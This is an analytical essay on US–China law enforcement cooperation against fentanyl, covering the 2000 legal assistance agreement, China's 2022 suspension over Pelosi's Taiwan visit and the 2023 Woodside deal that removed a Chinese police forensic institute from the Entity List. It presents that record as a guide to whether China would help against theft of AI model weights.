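# China's suspension and restoration of law enforcement cooperation with the United States, 2022–2025, and what it implies for a channel against AI model theft

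## The channels between American and Chinese law enforcement before 2022

If criminals in China obtained the stolen weights of an American AI model, could Washington count on the Chinese police to help? What does the two countries' record of cooperation against drugs, especially fentanyl, suggest?

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's permission.

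American and Chinese officials have worked together on drug control, with interruptions, for more than twenty years. The best-known interruption began in August 2022, when China halted counternarcotics and criminal-justice cooperation because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. By then the two governments had several channels, or standing arrangements through which their police, prosecutors or drug officials exchanged requests, evidence and intelligence. These channels differed a good deal in how far they obliged either government to answer requests.

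### The legal assistance agreement of 2000

The strongest obligation is in the Mutual Legal Assistance Agreement, which the two governments signed in Beijing on 19 June 2000. Barry McCaffrey, the White House drug policy chief, presented it that day as a drug-control measure. According to USINFO's *Transcript* of his press conference, he expected it to lead to talks on sharing strategic drug intelligence and to better coordination against money laundering.

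If a prosecutor in Ohio wants the records of a chemical seller in Wuhan, her request goes through the Attorney General, or someone the Attorney General designates, to the Chinese Ministry of Justice, under the U.S. Department of State's text of the agreement (2000). The agreement gives her no way to send it directly to the police in Wuhan. The request must be in writing, with a Chinese translation, and must set out the facts, the offenses and the possible punishments. The ministry then executes the request or arranges for the competent Chinese body to do so.

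Article 6 requires the side that receives a request to execute it promptly and to do "everything in its power" to that end. Article 3 weakens this duty considerably. The receiving side may refuse if the conduct is not a crime under its own law, if it regards the request as politically motivated, or if compliance would prejudice its sovereignty, security, public order or "other essential interests". It must consult before refusing and must give its reasons, but no court or arbitrator reviews them, and disputes that the two central authorities cannot settle go to diplomatic channels. Either government may end the agreement on six months' written notice. A government may also postpone a single request that would interfere with a case of its own, but the agreement has no procedure for suspending it as a whole. Private parties have no right to evidence under the agreement, so a company that had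 lost its data would depend on the Justice Department to request it.

In 2018 China added a domestic statute, the *Law of the People's Republic of China on International Mutual Legal Assistance* (China Daily, 2018), which makes the execution of foreign requests subject to Chinese law and puts all such assistance under the principles of equality and reciprocity. Reciprocity gives a ministry a legal justification for doing less whenever it thinks the other side is doing less.

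It is hard to establish how often the duty to answer produced an answer. *The Past, Present, and Future of United States-China Mutual Legal Assistance* (Scolaro 2019) attributes the thin literature to few notable cases and a lack of transparency. American officials gave one count during litigation in 2018 and 2019 over Chinese bank records and North Korean finance. The United States had sent fifty requests for bank records over about ten years. Thirty-five had produced no responsive records, and Washington judged most of the other fifteen replies inadequate or late. China's Ministry of Justice maintained that the mechanism worked, and the Americans conceded that some replies had satisfied their prosecutors. The count may be too bleak, because it covers only bank records and the officials who made it were justifying a decision to bypass the agreement. Still, for bank records, the one channel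 with a detailed duty to answer seems to have failed more often than it worked.

### Working groups and officers on the spot

The other channels impose no comparable duty. The Joint Liaison Group on Law Enforcement Cooperation dates from 1998, and a 2005 agreement made it permanent, with yearly meetings, according to JURIST's *China and US sign law enforcement cooperation agreement* (2005). The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes the November 2015 session in *The 13th Meeting of China-US Joint Liaison Group on Law Enforcement Cooperation* (2015). The Chinese delegation came from the foreign ministry, the Ministry of Public Security (MPS, the national police ministry), the supervision and justice ministries, the prosecution service and customs. The American delegation came from the State, Justice and Homeland Security departments and the FBI. Subgroups reported on fugitives, corruption,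 drugs, judicial assistance, cybercrime and the criminal enforcement of intellectual property. The group reviews the past year and plans the next one. It can usefully bring a neglected problem to the attention of senior officials, but it cannot make either side produce evidence.

In 2017 the two governments added a ministerial dialogue on law enforcement and cybersecurity. The commitments in the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue* are mostly statements of intention. For instance, both sides "intend" to keep using an existing hotline for urgent cyber incidents.

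The main body for drug intelligence is the Bilateral Drug Intelligence Working Group, in which the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) meets the MPS. Chinese reports call it the anti-drug intelligence exchange. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, dates it to 2002 and says the two sides take turns hosting. The U.S. Department of Justice (2015) described it as primarily a mechanism for exchanging law enforcement information. The DEA called the group annual in *Acting Administrator Chuck Rosenberg Meets With Drug Control Officials In China* (2017), but it cannot have met every year. The November 2024 meeting in Shanghai was the tenth, and the first since 2018, according to the DEA's *Tenth Bilateral Drug Intelligence Working Group in Shanghai, China* (2024). If the numbering starts in 2002, the group met nine times in its first seventeen years.

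A second drug group existed by 2015 under the name Counternarcotics Working Group. The Justice Department and the MPS led it, and it reported to the Joint Liaison Group. (The better-known body of that name first convened in January 2024.)

DEA officers have also worked from Beijing since at least the early 2000s, when DEA's country brief *China* listed a Beijing Country Office. China later approved more offices. By July 2022, the offices in Beijing, Shanghai and Hong Kong were operating but the one in Guangzhou was not, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2022). The FBI's presence in Beijing is less well documented publicly. *US, China Will Pool Resources In Drug Fight*, a press report on the 2000 signing archived by the Media Awareness Project, reports that an official thought the FBI might open an office there. An officer posted in China can call a Chinese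 counterpart the same day without going through the two justice ministries, but has no police powers there and gets only what the MPS chooses to provide.

None of these channels obliged either side to hand over a suspect. The two countries had no extradition treaty, which China Daily (2014) raised in connection with Chinese corruption fugitives, and at the 2017 dialogue they agreed only to look for "viable" fugitive cases. The lack of a treaty also affected American drug prosecutions. The Congressional Research Service reported that some Chinese nationals under US indictment for fentanyl trafficking remained at large in 2022, and that Beijing at times declined to help on the ground that the alleged conduct broke no Chinese law. That objection was often correct, given how the fentanyl trade works.

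### From the Chinese chemical seller to the American market

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that doctors use as a painkiller and anesthetic. The illegal trade now starts with precursors, the chemicals used to make drugs such as fentanyl. Many precursors also have lawful uses.

A Chinese company or broker sells the precursor, often online, and sends it by post, courier or commercial cargo. A Mexican criminal organization turns it into fentanyl and traffics the product into the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026) gives an official estimate of about 37,393 US deaths from synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, in 2025, down 52% from a peak of 77,695 in the twelve months to June 2023. The proceeds then need laundering, and the US Treasury assesses that Mexican cartels increasingly work with Chinese money-laundering organizations, according to the Congressional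 Research Service's *China Primer* (2024).

Liu (2026) cautioned a House subcommittee that China did not cause the American opioid crisis, which she said has roots in US demand, past overprescription and Mexican production. She still considered Chinese chemical, logistics and financial networks important risk points upstream. Their upstream position matters most for police work because the first sale happens on Chinese soil, where American agents cannot search or arrest anyone.

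Whether Chinese police can act there depends on scheduling, which makes it an offense to produce or sell a substance without permission. A Chinese firm may lawfully produce and export an unscheduled precursor, so China can refuse an American request about that firm on the first ground in article 3.

Precursor schedules are weak because they control only the chemicals they name. UN member states listed two fentanyl precursors, NPP and ANPP, in 2017, and China controlled both in February 2018. But fentanyl can be made in more than one way. A producer who cannot get ANPP can start from an earlier precursor or a related compound that no government has listed yet, and a seller in an industry as large as China's can supply it. In March 2022 the UN added three such chemicals (4-AP, boc-4-AP and norfentanyl). Four months later China had not reported controlling any of them. By May 2026 the international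 list had grown to seven fentanyl precursors. Each round of additions requires a decision at the UN and another in Beijing, but a seller can respond just by offering a different chemical.

### The bargain of 2018 and 2019

Finished fentanyl once posed the same difficulty, because chemists can alter the molecule slightly and get a variant that isn't on the list of controlled drugs. By late 2021 the International Narcotics Control Board, which monitors the drug treaties, knew of more than 150 fentanyl-related substances with no known legitimate use, and the UN drugs office thinks laboratories could make thousands. Finished fentanyl used to come to America directly from China, largely by mail. The DEA traced to China 97% of the high-purity fentanyl that officers seized from shipments in 2016 and 2017. Washington therefore wanted Beijing to control the whole class, so that any new variant would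 be illegal as soon as someone made it.

Xi Jinping promised Donald Trump in December 2018 that China would control all fentanyl-related substances. They were meeting on the sidelines of a G-20 summit in Buenos Aires, during a tariff dispute. China kept the promise in May 2019 by controlling every such substance not already on its schedules. It said it was acting in part "to respond to the U.S. side's concern".

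Direct shipments of fentanyl from China almost stopped after the class control, and the State Department wrote in March 2025 that "almost no fentanyl" had been found coming directly from China since then. Mexico became the main source from about 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Illicit Fentanyl and Mexico's Role* (2025), and Mexican producers bought their precursors in China. China had carried out its promise in full, yet American overdose deaths peaked three to four years later. The control had shifted China's trade from fentanyl to precursors that the class did not cover.

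Cooperation on individual cases improved in the same period. In November 2019 a Chinese court sentenced nine people for trafficking fentanyl to the United States, after a joint investigation that reportedly began with a Homeland Security tip in 2017. China's postal service was also sending electronic data on parcels before they arrived, which helped American customs officers identify suspicious ones.

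China's gains are less clear. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2022 that Chinese officials were frustrated that their help on drugs had not led to progress on other issues, such as trade. This is linkage, making cooperation on one matter depend on the other side's conduct in an unrelated one, though at this stage it was only a grievance. "Bargain" is a slightly generous word for 2018, because Beijing provided its help and then came to feel that Washington owed it something in return.

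### The Entity Listing of 2020

In January 2020 the American and Chinese drug agencies appeared to be on good terms. Uttam Dhillon, then acting head of the DEA, toured China's national narcotics laboratory in Beijing, and Liu Yuejin of China's narcotics control commission asked him to help send MPS officers to the United States for technical training. The DEA (2020) reported that both men thought their working relationship should be a stabilizing force.

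Four months later the US Commerce Department announced that it would put the laboratory's parent body, the MPS's Institute of Forensic Science, on the Entity List. Exporters need a license to supply American goods to the foreign bodies on this list. *Commerce Department to Add Nine Chinese Entities Related to Human Rights Abuses* gives the reason as complicity in the repression of Uighurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. The decision was unrelated to drugs, and eight companies were listed with the institute. The rule took effect on 5 June 2020. Commerce would presume refusal of licenses for most items and review a few categories case by case.

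According to the rule in the Federal Register (2020), a committee from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury decides who goes on the list. The committee can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. The rule does not list the Justice Department, which includes the DEA, as a member.

In September 2021 Beijing objected that the listing had seriously hampered its identification of fentanyl substances and its monitoring system, and had "greatly affected China's goodwill to help". Outsiders can hardly check the first claim, because they would have to know what American equipment and supplies the laboratory needed and could not get elsewhere. The second claim is a statement of policy that China would help less on drugs because of an American measure about Xinjiang.

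It is unclear how much of the decline the listing caused. The drug intelligence group had last met in 2018, so it had already missed a year before the listing or the pandemic. Covid restrictions then reportedly kept both drug working groups from meeting formally. The Treasury had added to Chinese irritation by sanctioning more than twenty people and firms in mainland China and Hong Kong over fentanyl. The State Department complained in 2021 that China "does not provide adequate responses to requests for information" on financial crime.

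Little information was moving through these channels even before the suspension. The Biden administration's drug strategy of April 2022 aimed to raise the number of real-time reports of precursor trafficking from China or India to North America from six in 2020 up to 14 by 2025. In July 2022 the Congressional Research Service judged that cooperation with China appeared to have waned. A month later, Beijing formally suspended cooperation that had already partly stopped.

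## What China suspended in August 2022, and what suspension means

House Speaker Nancy Pelosi landed in Taipei on 2 August 2022, the first Speaker to visit Taiwan in 25 years (Glaser, *US-China Relations Sink Further Amid Another Taiwan Strait Crisis*, 2022). China, which claims Taiwan as its territory, responded by holding military exercises around the island and imposing economic penalties on it. On 5 August, China also announced eight measures against the United States.

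### The eight countermeasures

In *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022), the Chinese Foreign Ministry canceled three sets of military meetings: talks between theater commanders (the officers in charge of regional commands), the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, and meetings on safety at sea under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. It suspended five kinds of civilian work: the repatriation of illegal immigrants, legal assistance in criminal matters, action against transnational crime, counternarcotics, and talks on climate change. It gave no end date for the suspensions and no conditions for lifting them.

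In the Chinese original, which the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *ITOW* (2022) reprints, the ministry also used two verbs, *quxiao* (cancel) for the military items and *zanting* (halt for the time being) for the rest. The verbs may differ only because one cancels a meeting but suspends continuing work, even though canceling sounds harsher. China canceled the meetings held under the maritime agreement, for example, without renouncing the agreement.

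Beijing did not suspend economic and trade talks. Knickmeyer, Rising and Miller (2022), in *China cuts off vital U.S. contacts over Pelosi Taiwan visit*, linked this to China's hope that President Biden would lift Trump's tariffs on its goods. Some military lines also stayed open, according to the White House spokesman John Kirby, and China's sanctions on Pelosi and her family were mainly symbolic. Beijing did punish Taiwan through trade. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that China blocked thousands of food imports from the island, including citrus fruit, some kinds of fish and biscuits.

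Beijing seems to have suspended cooperation mostly in areas where Washington needed its help more than it needed Washington's. American officials wanted China to act on drug precursors and carbon emissions, and to take back its nationals who were in the United States illegally. China kept the talks in which it might get the tariff relief it wanted. Legal assistance and cooperation on transnational crime fit this pattern less well. China wanted American help there too, above all with corruption suspects who had fled to the United States, so Beijing gave something up by suspending them. The military meetings are also an exception, since they protect both sides about equally.

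None of this proves that the ministry's choice was calculated. The ministry did not explain it, and may simply have listed whatever it could stop that Friday without hurting a Chinese exporter.

### Suspension and other ways of not cooperating

In a suspension, a government announces that it is halting a channel but leaves the underlying agreement in place. The case of the Ohio prosecutor who wants a Wuhan chemical seller's records can illustrate how this differs from the alternatives.

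If China refuses a prosecutor's request, she at least learns why, and China considers her next request separately. If China stalls, it never formally refuses. It replies politely to her reminders, then sends a thin answer after her trial or none at all, and it can always blame workload or a missing document. If China terminates the agreement, she has nothing to file a request under once the notice period ends, until the two governments negotiate a new agreement.

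When China suspends cooperation, the agreement still exists, but Beijing has announced in advance that it will not act on US requests, whatever their merits. Beijing can lift the suspension with a second announcement, without negotiating or ratifying anything. Because a suspension is easy to impose and reverse, it is useful in bargaining. Delaying requests without saying so is even easier, but it is harder to bargain with because a government cannot easily offer to end a delay it denies.

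The 2000 legal assistance agreement almost certainly remained in force after August 2022, since the ministry's list announces a halt to cooperation but contains no notice of termination. The agreement has no procedure for a general suspension, however, which makes the halt hard to justify under its terms. Beijing could cite the exception for sovereignty, and Jing Quan, a minister at the Chinese embassy in Washington, did tell reporters that the visit had seriously infringed China's sovereignty. But the exception applies when complying with a request would harm sovereignty, and handing over a chemical seller's bank records would not. Washington could raise that objection only with Beijing.

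### What still passed between the two governments

The fullest American account of how the suspension worked in practice comes from a hearing on 15 February 2023, transcribed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Countering Illicit Fentanyl Trafficking* (2024). Todd Robinson, the assistant secretary of state responsible for narcotics and law enforcement, described "very limited engagement" with China on drugs and said that Ambassador Burns in Beijing had held some conversations at ministerial level. A few minutes later he said, "They are not talking to us, really, about it." In her written statement for the hearing, Milgram (2023), then head of the DEA, wrote that China had suspended all counternarcotics cooperation and that her agency was still willing to engage.

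Senior officials could therefore still raise the subject, though they did not always do so in public. The White House summary of Biden's meeting with Xi on 14 November 2022 did not mention fentanyl, and Robinson told the senators he did not know whether the presidents had discussed it.

Robinson also said that China remained active in the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, where it had agreed to the precursor controls of March 2022. That vote came five months before the suspension, so it doesn't show how China behaved afterward. His more relevant example was that India, Pakistan, Mexico and Canada had all pressed Beijing to watch its precursor exports more closely. Some American requests may therefore have reached Beijing through other governments.

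It is harder to establish whether a DEA officer in Beijing could still pass on a tip. None of the eight countermeasures expelled anyone. Just before the suspension, the State Department was paying for a Justice Department legal adviser at the Beijing embassy, according to the Senate Drug Caucus' *Questions for the Record* (2022). But the written statements by Milgram and Robinson contain no example of a request that China had answered since August. One later Chinese case began with a DEA tip from 2023, but that tip could have come in the last weeks of the year, after the Woodside summit. Most likely, staff stayed in place and ambassadors and ministers talked occasionally, but casework nearly stopped.

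Climate contacts recovered sooner. John Kerry, the US climate envoy, met Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, in Beijing in July 2023, four months before Woodside, as Hong Kong Free Press reported in *Tackling climate crisis requires new definition of China-US cooperation, John Kerry says* (2023). The five civilian fields did not have to restart together, even though China had suspended them on the same day in a single list.

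During 2023 Washington also indicted and sanctioned chemical sellers, which it could do without Chinese consent. These measures left suspects out of reach, however. According to Mexico News Daily's *DEA*, prosecutors charged 28 members of one Sinaloa Cartel network, but 20 remained at large in China and Mexico, and Milgram could say only that the DEA was requesting their arrest.

Beijing answered that American sanctions had "seriously eroded" cooperation against drugs and that the United States was to blame for its own fentanyl problem, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Senator James Risch, citing State Department staff, told the hearing more bluntly that the Chinese were telling Americans to quit using drugs.

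### Linkage as a doctrine

Beijing had explained the principle behind the suspension eleven months earlier. On 1 September 2021 Wang Yi, then foreign minister, spoke by video to Kerry, who was in Tianjin for climate negotiations. Washington hoped to treat climate as an "oasis" in a bad relationship. Wang replied that an oasis surrounded by deserts would sooner or later turn to desert too, and that climate cooperation "cannot be divorced from the overall situation of China-U.S. relations", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2021).

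Wang explicitly linked climate cooperation to the wider relationship and attached demands. He said the United States should stop treating China as a threat and a rival, stop "containing and suppressing" it, and respond to the lists of grievances and limits that China had already put forward. He also said cooperation should not be "one-way traffic". He presented the decay of the climate talks as something that would happen by itself if relations stayed bad, and did not threaten to end them. In August 2022, however, his own ministry decided to suspend them.

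Kerry rejected the connection, saying he had told the Chinese that climate is "not ideological, not partisan, and not a geostrategic weapon". *U.S. climate envoy Kerry urges China to keep politics out* (Stanway, 2021) described a disagreement over method, in which Washington had long hoped to keep climate apart from trade, human rights and the origins of Covid, while Beijing believed these matters belonged together. Kerry was badly placed to settle it because his remit covered only climate and the Biden administration would not trade concessions elsewhere for progress on emissions, as Shi argued in *Climate crisis*, a column that described China's aim as a grand bargain.

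China applied the same principle to drugs. "China subordinates its counternarcotics cooperation to the geostrategic relationship with the United States," Vanda Felbab-Brown of the Brookings Institution told a congressional hearing in 2023, according to Semafor. The concession that restored the talks in November 2023 was much smaller than some China specialists had thought necessary. Semafor had reported that they expected no real cooperation on fentanyl unless Washington made a major concession on something like Taiwan or high-tech trade.

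Linking cooperation to other disputes need not stop work that China has its own reasons to do. Stanway quotes Alex Wang, a professor at UCLA, who pointed out that Chinese leaders say they cut emissions because it benefits China. If they mean it, bad relations with Washington should not slow them down. Similarly, China stopped helping the United States on drugs but kept enforcing its own drug laws, and the large direct shipments of finished fentanyl that its 2019 class control had ended did not return. The suspension withheld help that China had little reason of its own to give, such as tracing an unscheduled chemical to a buyer in Mexico.

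### Duty or favor

American officials replied that China owed this cooperation to everyone. *US seeks to dial down tension over Taiwan Strait*, from Radio Free Asia, reports that Secretary of State Antony Blinken, speaking in Manila the day after the announcement, said Beijing had shut down eight areas in which the two countries had been able to work together. VOA quotes him as saying that governments should not "hold hostage" matters of global concern because of their differences, and that ending climate talks "doesn't punish the United States — it punishes the world". On police work, Business Standard reported his narrower argument that cooperation on transnational crime and drugs helps keep people safe in China as well as in America.

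Rahul Gupta, the White House drug policy director, told the Senate that a country that wants to show global leadership must act as a leader on global issues, and that there was "no excuse for inaction".

Chinese officials described the same cooperation as a kindness. Qin Gang, then ambassador in Washington and later foreign minister, claimed in 2022 that China had done everything possible "out of goodwill". According to VOA, a foreign ministry spokesman said China had helped the United States with its fentanyl abuse in a "humanitarian spirit". If the help is a gift, China can withdraw it without breaking a promise, and may expect some gratitude for as long as it continues.

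Each side is partly right. When the UN lists a chemical, the drug conventions require member states to control it, as Robinson (2023) explained in his written statement for the February hearing. That duty does not depend on good relations with Washington. The 2000 agreement also requires China to answer requests for evidence. But much of what the United States was asking for in 2023, as listed in Robinson's statement, goes beyond either duty. Washington wanted China to share more information on chemical flows, enforce customs agreements on the declaration of cargo, and make chemical companies check that their customers had a legitimate need. China could plausibly call such checks a favor when the precursor was unlisted and had lawful uses.

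Washington also let the wider relationship affect how it handled drugs. The 2020 Entity Listing over Xinjiang was one example. In January 2023, days before Blinken was due to visit China, the Treasury announced sanctions on Mexican traffickers and named China as the source of their precursors. The State Department's parallel statement did not mention China. Senator Bill Hagerty asked Robinson whether his bureau had argued with the East Asia bureau about the omission, and Robinson conceded there had been a debate. Softening a press statement before a visit is far less serious than halting a channel, but American drug diplomacy was not as separate from other issues as Kerry's principle would require.

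### Whether the Taiwan visit caused the breakdown

In autumn 2022 Gupta called the visit a "pretext to step back from cooperation" and said that American requests to work with Beijing had stalled, Lo reports in *White House confirms China has stopped anti-drug cooperation*. Gupta had a motive for calling it a pretext. If the visit was the real cause, the third most senior politician in his country, a member of his own party, was responsible for the loss of China's cooperation on fentanyl.

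The chronology supports him anyway, at least on drugs. According to Milgram's written statement, China began repeatedly declining diplomatic and congressional requests to stop precursors from going to Mexico in 2019. VOA also reports that China had been backing away since 2019. Brookings' *The limits of renewed US-China counternarcotics cooperation* says China had "eviscerated" the collaboration in recent years before suspending it altogether in 2022. By then the drug intelligence group had not met for almost four years.

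Gupta himself complicated the account when he complained that Beijing had stopped "the progress that was being worked on". There may have been some progress. In July 2022 the State Department was still pressing China "at the senior-most levels" for meaningful action, which shows that the two sides were talking but is little evidence that China was about to agree.

If cooperation was already failing before Pelosi's visit, something else must explain it, and China blamed the Entity Listing of 2020. Senator Chris Murphy told the February hearing that Qin had made this case to him in person, and asked Robinson whether the listing had really damaged the two governments' ability to work together. Robinson replied, "The short answer is no." He said that only one part of a large facility was on the list, that the narcotics laboratory was not, and that China was using the matter "as an excuse not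 to engage with us".

Matthew Axelrod, the assistant secretary of commerce for export enforcement, later gave Congress a different answer. He testified that Washington had taken the institute off the list because the listing was "an impediment to getting China's cooperation on fentanyl", as the South China Morning Post's *China 'not willing' to cooperate on fentanyl crisis* reported. Each man was defending the policy of the time, since Robinson spoke while the administration was keeping the listing and Axelrod spoke after it had dropped it. The two statements are still compatible. If China used the listing as an excuse for long enough, the listing would become an impediment to cooperation, and whether the laboratory was really short of equipment would hardly matter.

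Climate talks, unlike cooperation on drugs, were going well before the visit. The two countries had reached a deal at the Glasgow climate conference in 2021, their envoys had met several times, and China had no grievance over climate comparable to the Entity Listing. The visit is therefore by far the best explanation for why the climate talks stopped on 5 August. For drugs, the visit explains the date and form of the halt much better than it explains the loss of cooperation, most of which had happened earlier.

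Suspending counternarcotics cooperation is unlikely to have changed the number of US overdose deaths much in either direction, because the two countries were cooperating so little by mid-2022. Gupta warned in August 2022 that China's refusal would lead to American deaths, and The Washington Times (2022) reported fears of a sharp increase in overdoses. But the same article noted that fentanyl seizures were already soaring before the talks ended, with 2,130 pounds seized in July alone. Deaths from synthetic opioids began to fall before cooperation resumed, though they might have fallen sooner with Chinese help.

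The effect on Chinese officials was probably greater. Before August, an MPS officer who wanted to answer an American tip could do so as routine work, even if his superiors were unenthusiastic. Afterward, he would have been acting against a policy his government had publicly announced. The suspension also meant that American prosecutors with fraud or murder cases now faced the same obstacle as those with fentanyl cases.

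China could still act alone after the suspension. It could have tightened the labeling of chemical exports or required sellers to know their customers without American cooperation. Robinson complained in February 2023 that China was doing neither, and it had not done so before the suspension either.

The announcement also changed the bargaining. From 2019 to 2022, American officials could complain that China was doing less and less, but Beijing maintained that it was helping, so the two governments had no agreed fact to negotiate about. After 5 August, both agreed that cooperation had stopped, and Beijing could make a definite offer to restore it.

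## What restoration cost at Woodside

China made that offer on the condition that Washington first take the MPS's Institute of Forensic Science off the Entity List, where the Commerce Department had put it in 2020 over repression in Xinjiang. Commerce removed it on 16 November 2023, the day after Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, and agreed to resume cooperation against drugs. Their agreement came 467 days after the suspension, and the new Counternarcotics Working Group first met on 30 January 2024, after 543 days.

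### Paying for cooperation and removing an obstacle

A price is a concession, unrelated to the channel's subject, that one side makes so that cooperation will start or resume. Lower tariffs would have been a price if China had asked for them, because tariffs don't affect whether a police officer can trace a chemical. By contrast, if American law had forbidden the DEA to send drug samples to Chinese chemists, repealing the ban would have removed an obstacle to joint testing. One way to tell a price from the removal of an obstacle is to ask whether the police could have done the work without the concession, had both governments wanted them to.

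The institute is a hard case because it is a police laboratory that the United States had sanctioned for reasons unrelated to drugs. Chinese officials said the listing undermined their access to American equipment for counternarcotics work, according to *U.S. Seeks to Revive China's Help in Fighting Fentanyl Production*, the criminal justice association NCJA's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. To that extent, lifting it removed an obstacle. But the listing was also a public accusation of human rights abuse against part of China's national police, and withdrawing that accusation does not in itself help drug enforcement.

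Some Chinese commentators thought the United States was only giving back what it should never have taken. Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called the delisting a way for Washington to "rectify its past errors" (Yu, 2023, *US removes Chinese institutions from 'Entity List' over narcotics*). The removal did leave China no better off than in early 2020, before the listing, but it lifted a sanction that was already two years old in August 2022, when the suspension began. August 2022 is the better baseline for working out what the United States gave up to end the suspension.

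The concession was also unrelated to the stated reason for the suspension, Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Biden told reporters at Woodside that he was not going to change American policy on Taiwan, and China resumed cooperation anyway. Washington could not have learned from China's August 2022 announcement what it would have to concede.

### The demand before the summit

China had complained about the listing before it suspended cooperation. Yu cites a June 2022 Foreign Ministry report, two months before the Pelosi visit, in which the ministry blamed the listing for seriously hindering China's fentanyl monitoring.

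The American position softened during 2023. In February, Todd Robinson of the State Department told senators that the listing did not really damage cooperation. In June, shortly before Secretary of State Blinken visited Beijing, Robinson told Reuters that "just un-listing it isn't going to happen", because the institute was on the list for a number of reasons. But he said in the same interview, carried in the Washington Free Beacon's *Biden Admin Vows To 'Make Every Effort' To Cooperate With China*, that "everything is on the table", depending on China's response. He did not find China's wish for concessions "that unusual".

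Blinken proposed a new working group in Beijing. Chinese officials replied that the institute had to come off the list first, according to the NCJA summary. They also told him that his demand for action against Chinese suppliers amounted to "forcing others to take medicine for one's own illness". That remark appears in a review of the period by Sourabh Gupta (2024), in *Biden-Xi Woodside Summit and the Slow Rehabilitation of US-PRC Ties*. (He is not Rahul Gupta, the White House drug policy director.)

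The Wall Street Journal reported on 24 July that the administration was weighing whether to lift sanctions in exchange for cooperation. A week later, a group of House Republicans said in a letter that they did not support lifting sanctions as a condition for cooperation and were considering legislation to prevent it (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2023).

In October a delegation of six senators led by Chuck Schumer met Xi for 80 minutes and raised fentanyl during the visit. Chinese officials expressed sympathy for the victims, but China still refused to discuss cooperation until Washington lifted the sanction, according to the Imperial Valley Press (2024).

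### The exchange in November 2023

China seems to have acted slightly before the summit. At the beginning of November, it sent its first reports in nearly three years to IONICS, a database through which the International Narcotics Control Board shares information on suspicious shipments, according to the White House fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Continues Progress on Fight Against Global Illicit Drug Trafficking* (2023). In January 2024 an American official told reporters that China had submitted 145 incidents after the presidents met, but this may have been a later total. The fact sheet is better evidence for when the reports began, because the White House published it on 16 November, the day after the summit, and could hardly have mistaken the order of events.

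By 13 November, two days before the summit, Bloomberg had reported that Biden would lift the sanctions in exchange for China's help, according to Filter's *China to Target Fentanyl Precursors, Deepening the Synthetic Drug War*. The removal rule's docket number, 231114-0268, appears to begin with a date, which would mean the Commerce Department had opened the file by 14 November. Officials on both sides had probably settled the bargain before the presidents announced it.

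The two governments announced only half of the deal. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) welcomed the resumption of cooperation and the creation of a working group. In *The President's News Conference in Woodside, California*, Biden (2023) said the two countries were restarting counternarcotics work and, when asked whether he trusted Xi, answered "trust but verify". Neither the readout nor Biden mentioned the institute, and neither did Xinhua's two-sentence report, *Xi, Biden agree to establish working group on counternarcotics cooperation* (2023).

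The next day, Thursday 16 November, the two governments acted within hours of each other. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List Removal* (2023), the Commerce Department rule that delisted the institute, was filed at 8:45 a.m. in Washington, or 9:45 p.m. in Beijing. China's narcotics control commission issued a circular to chemical firms the same Thursday, according to Xinhua's *China cautions against sale of substances capable of producing narcotics* (2023). Other Chinese reports date the circular to Friday, perhaps because it became public then. The commission also confirmed the delisting on its Weibo account on Friday, according to Caixin's *U.S. Removes China Security Ministry Institute From Export Blacklist* (2023).

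The circular included a list of 51 precursors that the United States controls. The commission told firms to be careful with orders from the United States and Mexico, including orders for pill presses, which turn powder into tablets, and to pay attention to the importing country's laws. It also warned them about "long-arm jurisdiction" and "entrapment" by foreign police, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-China relations*. The circular thus alerted Chinese sellers to possible DEA stings as well as to possible traffickers.

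Xinhua describes the circular as a summary of provisions on drug control, so it probably created no new offense. The White House still expected a lot from it, pointing out that seizures of fentanyl shipped from China had fallen drastically after a similar one in 2019. But China also made every fentanyl-related substance illegal that year, and it had no comparable ban on precursors to back up the 2023 circular.

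China may have warned firms before the summit as well. Brookings' *US-China relations and fentanyl and precursor cooperation in 2024* says the commission had already notified pharmaceutical companies that it was enforcing precursor export controls, and had taken down some sellers' websites.

### The slow restart

China suspended cooperation with one announcement, but restarting it took several weeks. On 22 December, Foreign Ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin said the two countries' drug control agencies were "gradually resuming" regular communication, according to the Global Times. CGTN reported that he also said China had responded to an American request to verify leads in certain cases, and that officials were still discussing how to set up the working group.

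Wang also said that China had begun special operations against fentanyl and its precursors since the Americans withdrew their sanctions. His remark, reported by the journalist Liu in *China cracks down on fentanyl as drug control talks with US restart*, puts the American concession first. Four days later, China Daily reversed the order in its editorial *US should cherish good momentum created in its counternarcotics cooperation with China* (2023), writing that China intensified its campaigns after the summit and the United States "responded by lifting sanctions". The editorial must be wrong about the order if it means the operations Wang described, though its version suits a government that prefers to be seen as giving help freely.

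### Whether the listing was a barrier

The State Department's spokesman, Matthew Miller, defended the removal on 16 November by calling the listing "a barrier to achieving cooperation" on precursors. There is a reasonable case for this. Chemists who track new drugs need instruments and reference samples, and the listing effectively barred the institute from most American goods. Robinson had said that the listing did not cover the narcotics laboratory, but Chinese officials described the sanctioned institute as including the laboratory's address, and a cautious American exporter might well have refused to ship there. China had also been making this complaint since 2021, so it did not invent it after the Pelosi visit as leverage.

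The listing may have hampered drug testing, but it did not stop China from doing most of what Washington was asking for, which counts against the practical version of the argument. China resumed its IONICS reports while the institute was still on the list, and it did not need American laboratory equipment to write to chemical companies or close a seller's website.

Washington could also have modified the institute's Entity List entry instead of removing it. The committee that runs the list could have kept the institute on it while making drug-testing equipment easier to license. That would have been enough if equipment had been the only problem. The public record does not show whether American officials offered this, but China's stated demand was for Washington to lift the sanction itself.

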